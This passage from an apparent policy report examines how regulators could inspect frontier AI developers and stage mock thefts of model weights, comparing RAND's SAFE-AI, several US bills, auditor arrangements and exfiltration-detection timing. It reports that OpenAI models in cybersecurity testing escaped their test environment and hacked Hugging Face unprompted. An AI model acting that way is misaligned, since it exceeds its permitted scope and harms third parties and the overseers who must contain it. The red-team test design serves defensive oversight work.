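Mitch and colleagues would cap a developer's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, for example 2 percent. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would have a cap of $400 million, which the fines would reach after 78 days. A developer with revenue of $500 million would have a cap of $10 million, which the initial fine would reach, so daily fines would add nothing. The cap keeps fines from ruining a small company, but once fines reach it, the regulator would have to rely on its power to halt training.

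### Three alternatives

RAND's other options put less pressure on developers. Under one, called SecureAI, a developer would have to meet security standards before federal agencies could use its models. The White House budget office could start the program with a policy memo, without waiting for Congress. An outside assessor would examine the developer, and the government could withdraw the developer's authorization if its security weakened.

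SecureAI would address a gap in the current rules. Agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developer doesn't have to apply the full set of cloud controls to the systems where it builds those models. SecureAI's weakness is that a developer can avoid the standards by giving up its federal business.

Another option is an industry consortium that certifies its members. A member would register its model, assess its own security and hire an outside auditor. A committee would then decide whether to list the company in a public registry. The consortium could expel a member or publicize its failures, but companies might not join if they expected it to do either. The remaining option is self-regulation, with voluntary help from the government.

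Mitch and colleagues rate the four options like this:

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation and cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments about how each option would work, because there was too little public data to compare the results of existing regimes. The researchers also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts were reluctant to be interviewed during the change of administration. A "high" security rating therefore means that the regulator could demand the most, not that SAFE-AI has been shown to prevent the most thefts.

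An AI regulator could collect that evidence if Congress required it to record inspections and attack tests in a consistent form from the start and, unlike CISA, to keep the data usable.

### Who would do the inspecting

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. For security, the bills differ mainly in whether government employees or private organizations would conduct the evaluations.

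The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill is separate from RAND's SAFE-AI plan.

The sponsors had published an outline two weeks earlier. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention theft of weights. Evaluators already working inside an AI company could also check its security, but the law would have to assign them that job and ensure they had the expertise to do it.

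Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model and use independent verification organizations instead of government testers. Approval before release does little to prevent theft of the weights during training or internal use.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published in June. That draft would have required a developer's safety framework to cover the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights, according to Roll Call. Large developers would have had to hire a verifier licensed through CAISI to check them twice a year, and violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

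The June verifiers would also have judged whether the framework was adequate. That is a stronger check than the Illinois audit, which measures a developer against promises that may be weak. However, verifiers need a standard for judging adequacy. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office describes security guidelines that CAISI would write on subjects such as supply chains and model tampering, but they would be voluntary.

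In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the part of the draft on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so even if it keeps the June clause on weights, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same defenses. With a design-basis threat, both would assess those defenses against the same attacker.

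None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November policy paper, proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test during development whether a company's safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse. The paper cites federal oversight of nuclear plants and big banks, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories. The examiners' role would be limited to national security and exclude content moderation and business decisions.

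| Plan | Who examines the developer | When | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SAFE-AI | Government inspectors and attack teams | Regularly | A main purpose of the plan |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | Absent from the sponsors' November announcement |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | Absent from the comparison by Hashim and colleagues |
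| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Twice a year in the June draft | The June draft required frameworks to cover the security of weights |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the company | During development | Examiners test protection against it |

Some developers accept binding security rules in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. Including the hosts is sensible because a thief can steal a model from a host's server as well as from the developer's.

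### Staging a theft

The attack test in SAFE-AI is the closest equivalent to a nuclear force-on-force exercise. Mitch and colleagues suggest who might run it but do not give detailed rules, so the version below is an illustration.

The regulator would choose the testers, so that a developer could not hire a weak team. NSA and CISA teams already test defense contractors for free. But keeping out even a very good team would be little proof that a developer could stop the attackers in the illustrative design-basis threat, who have 100 specialists and 12 months. Ten testers working for eight weeks would put in 80 person-weeks, about 1.5 percent of the 5,200 available to those attackers.

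The testers therefore need a head start. The developer could give them a map of its network, an employee's login, and control of one server, as if they had already broken in through an unknown software flaw. Two employees could play corrupt insiders and do whatever the testers asked, using only their normal access. The testers could then concentrate on the defenses closest to the weights, without having to bribe anyone or spend weeks waiting for someone to open a malicious email attachment.

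Testers would try to steal a substitute file, because sending them real weights would create another copy to protect. A file of random numbers is the simplest substitute, but it can't answer customers' questions or shrink under compression as real weights do. A large open-weight model would be more realistic, and losing it would do no harm because anyone can already download it. The developer would rename the file and store it beside the real weights, under the same controls. Hardly anyone should know which file is the substitute, or the security team might give it special attention.

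Testers who reach the substitute could probably reach the real weights too. A referee should therefore record everything they do, and after the exercise the developer should replace every password and key they obtained.

A written agreement would list the machines that the testers could attack, bar the testers from customers' data, and let the referee stop the exercise at any time. Cloud companies and suppliers would also have to sign if the testers' route crossed their systems. Without the owners' permission, the testers could be committing a crime.

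If testers use AI models, as a realistic attacker would, a written list of the machines they may attack is not enough. OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target it. According to OpenAI, the models were undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. In a mock theft, the attacking models should run on a network that physically connects only to the listed machines, and a person should be able to cut the connection.

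An AI developer's security staff should not know the date of a test attack. Nuclear plants get notice partly because surprising armed guards is dangerous, but there is hardly any such danger when the attack comes over a network. The regulator could tell two or three executives that a test would happen within the next six months. It would still have to coordinate with any armed guards before a physical entry.

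The test also needs a clear definition of failure. For a two-terabyte substitute file, taking a compressed copy of 125 gigabytes would be enough. The repair deadlines here come from SAFE-AI:

| Result | What the testers achieved | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | None of the file left the developer's systems | Fix the weaknesses they found within 90 days |
| Partial failure | Some of the file left, but too little to use | Fix the weaknesses within 90 days and repeat the test |
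| Failure | A usable copy left | Add temporary protection at once, fix the weaknesses within 30 days and repeat the test |

Some repairs take longer than 30 days, especially if they involve buildings or chips. Until such a repair is finished, the developer could move the weights off the affected machines or reduce the limit on outgoing data. Each temporary measure should have an end date, because at Y-12 such measures became an excuse for leaving cameras broken.

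Passing a few tests would not prove that the weights were safe. A developer that can stop only 40 percent of test attacks still has about a 6 percent chance of stopping three in a row (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attack in 20 would succeed, a developer would have to stop 59 independent test attacks in a row, and nobody can run that many.

The timing of a test attack is more informative than its result alone. If a developer limits unexplained outgoing data to 4 gigabytes a day, sending 125 gigabytes takes about 31 days. Staff who notice the transfer after 20 days and need three more to cut it off stop the theft with about eight days to spare. If they notice after 30 days and still need three more, they are about two days too late. The regulator could record how long staff take to notice and cut off the transfer in each test, and track whether the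 developer improves.

### Inspectors who know the weak points

Inspection creates a security risk. Someone who has read a developer's security plan and the testers' report knows where to attack, and a regulator that stored these documents for every developer would be a prime target for spies. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit one inspector than several engineers.

Rules can reduce the risk that inspections leak information useful to a thief. An inspector needs to see how a developer protects a file, but does not need to copy the file or take the security plan away. Inspectors could read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, as Illinois lets developers require of their auditors. The regulator could keep only its findings and the repair deadlines, use separate teams for different developers, and vet inspectors at least as strictly as employees who can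 access the weights. The testers' report also becomes less useful to a thief as the developer fixes the faults it describes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that inspections cut the yearly chance of theft from 20 percent to 12 percent but leaks from inspectors added one percentage point. The developer would still be much safer at 13 percent. The benefit would be smaller if inspectors could copy whatever they liked, so the "full access" in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* should mean freedom to enter, watch and ask questions, but not a login that can export weights.

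### Too few experts

People who can attack or defend a frontier developer's systems are scarce, and companies can pay them more than the government can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, warns that oversight would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Other regulators have struggled to keep up. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators enforcing patient data rules fell by 30 percent, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

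But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, and suggests that having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building up a private industry of assessors. Twelve inspectors for each of the five would total 60, the same number of investigators the health regulator had at its lowest point. An attack team can also be small, since three researchers broke into OpenAI using a commercial AI model.

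SAFE-AI could waste some of this advantage. It would require yearly audits of developers in its middle tier, which starts at 10^23 training operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and thieves have little reason to steal a model of that quality when they can download better ones. A regulator short of experts should start with the top tier and let developers in the lower tiers certify themselves.

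Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given how fast AI is advancing. But the government could use that time to hire inspectors and run trial attack tests with developers that volunteer, which would help it avoid a backlog like the chemical program's.

### When the developer pays the auditor

A private auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. The White House accord has the same problem, because each company will choose the auditor it must hire by December 31.

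Supporters of private verifiers expect a competitive market to adapt to new technology faster than written rules can. Competition might produce better testing methods, but it might also favor the most lenient verifiers. Licensing verifiers helps only if the licensing agency can recognize bad work and is willing to withdraw a license.

The regulator could avoid much of the conflict of interest by assigning an auditor to each developer and paying for the audits from a fund that all developers pay into. Given the failures of the payment card scanners, it could also test the auditors, for example by planting known flaws in a practice network and counting how many each auditor found. Government attack tests would provide another check. If the testers stole a developer's weights a month after a clean audit, the regulator could investigate whether the auditor should have noticed the weakness.

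### Software that changes every day

A developer may change its software many times a day, so an inspection report can be out of date within a week. If a serious fault appears at a random moment and only inspectors can find it, yearly inspections leave it open for six months on average. Inspections twice a year reduce the average to three months, and a weekly automatic scan reduces it to three and a half days. Mitch and colleagues include regular scans in SAFE-AI partly for this reason. But scans find only the faults that their makers thought to look for, so they cannot replace inspectors or attack tests.

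The regulator could require notice of a few important changes, such as moving weights to a new data center, adding a supplier with access to them, or changing who can approve copying them. Inspectors could review smaller changes afterwards, as they do at reactors. The regulator should not try to approve every software update, because that would stop the developer from working and might delay urgent security fixes.

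Inspectors on an annual visit can also check whether the controls were working on days picked at random from the past year, if the developer keeps its logs on a separate system that its engineers cannot alter. If someone had switched off a required check on 10 percent of days, inspectors who examined 30 random days would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of those days (1 − 0.9^30).
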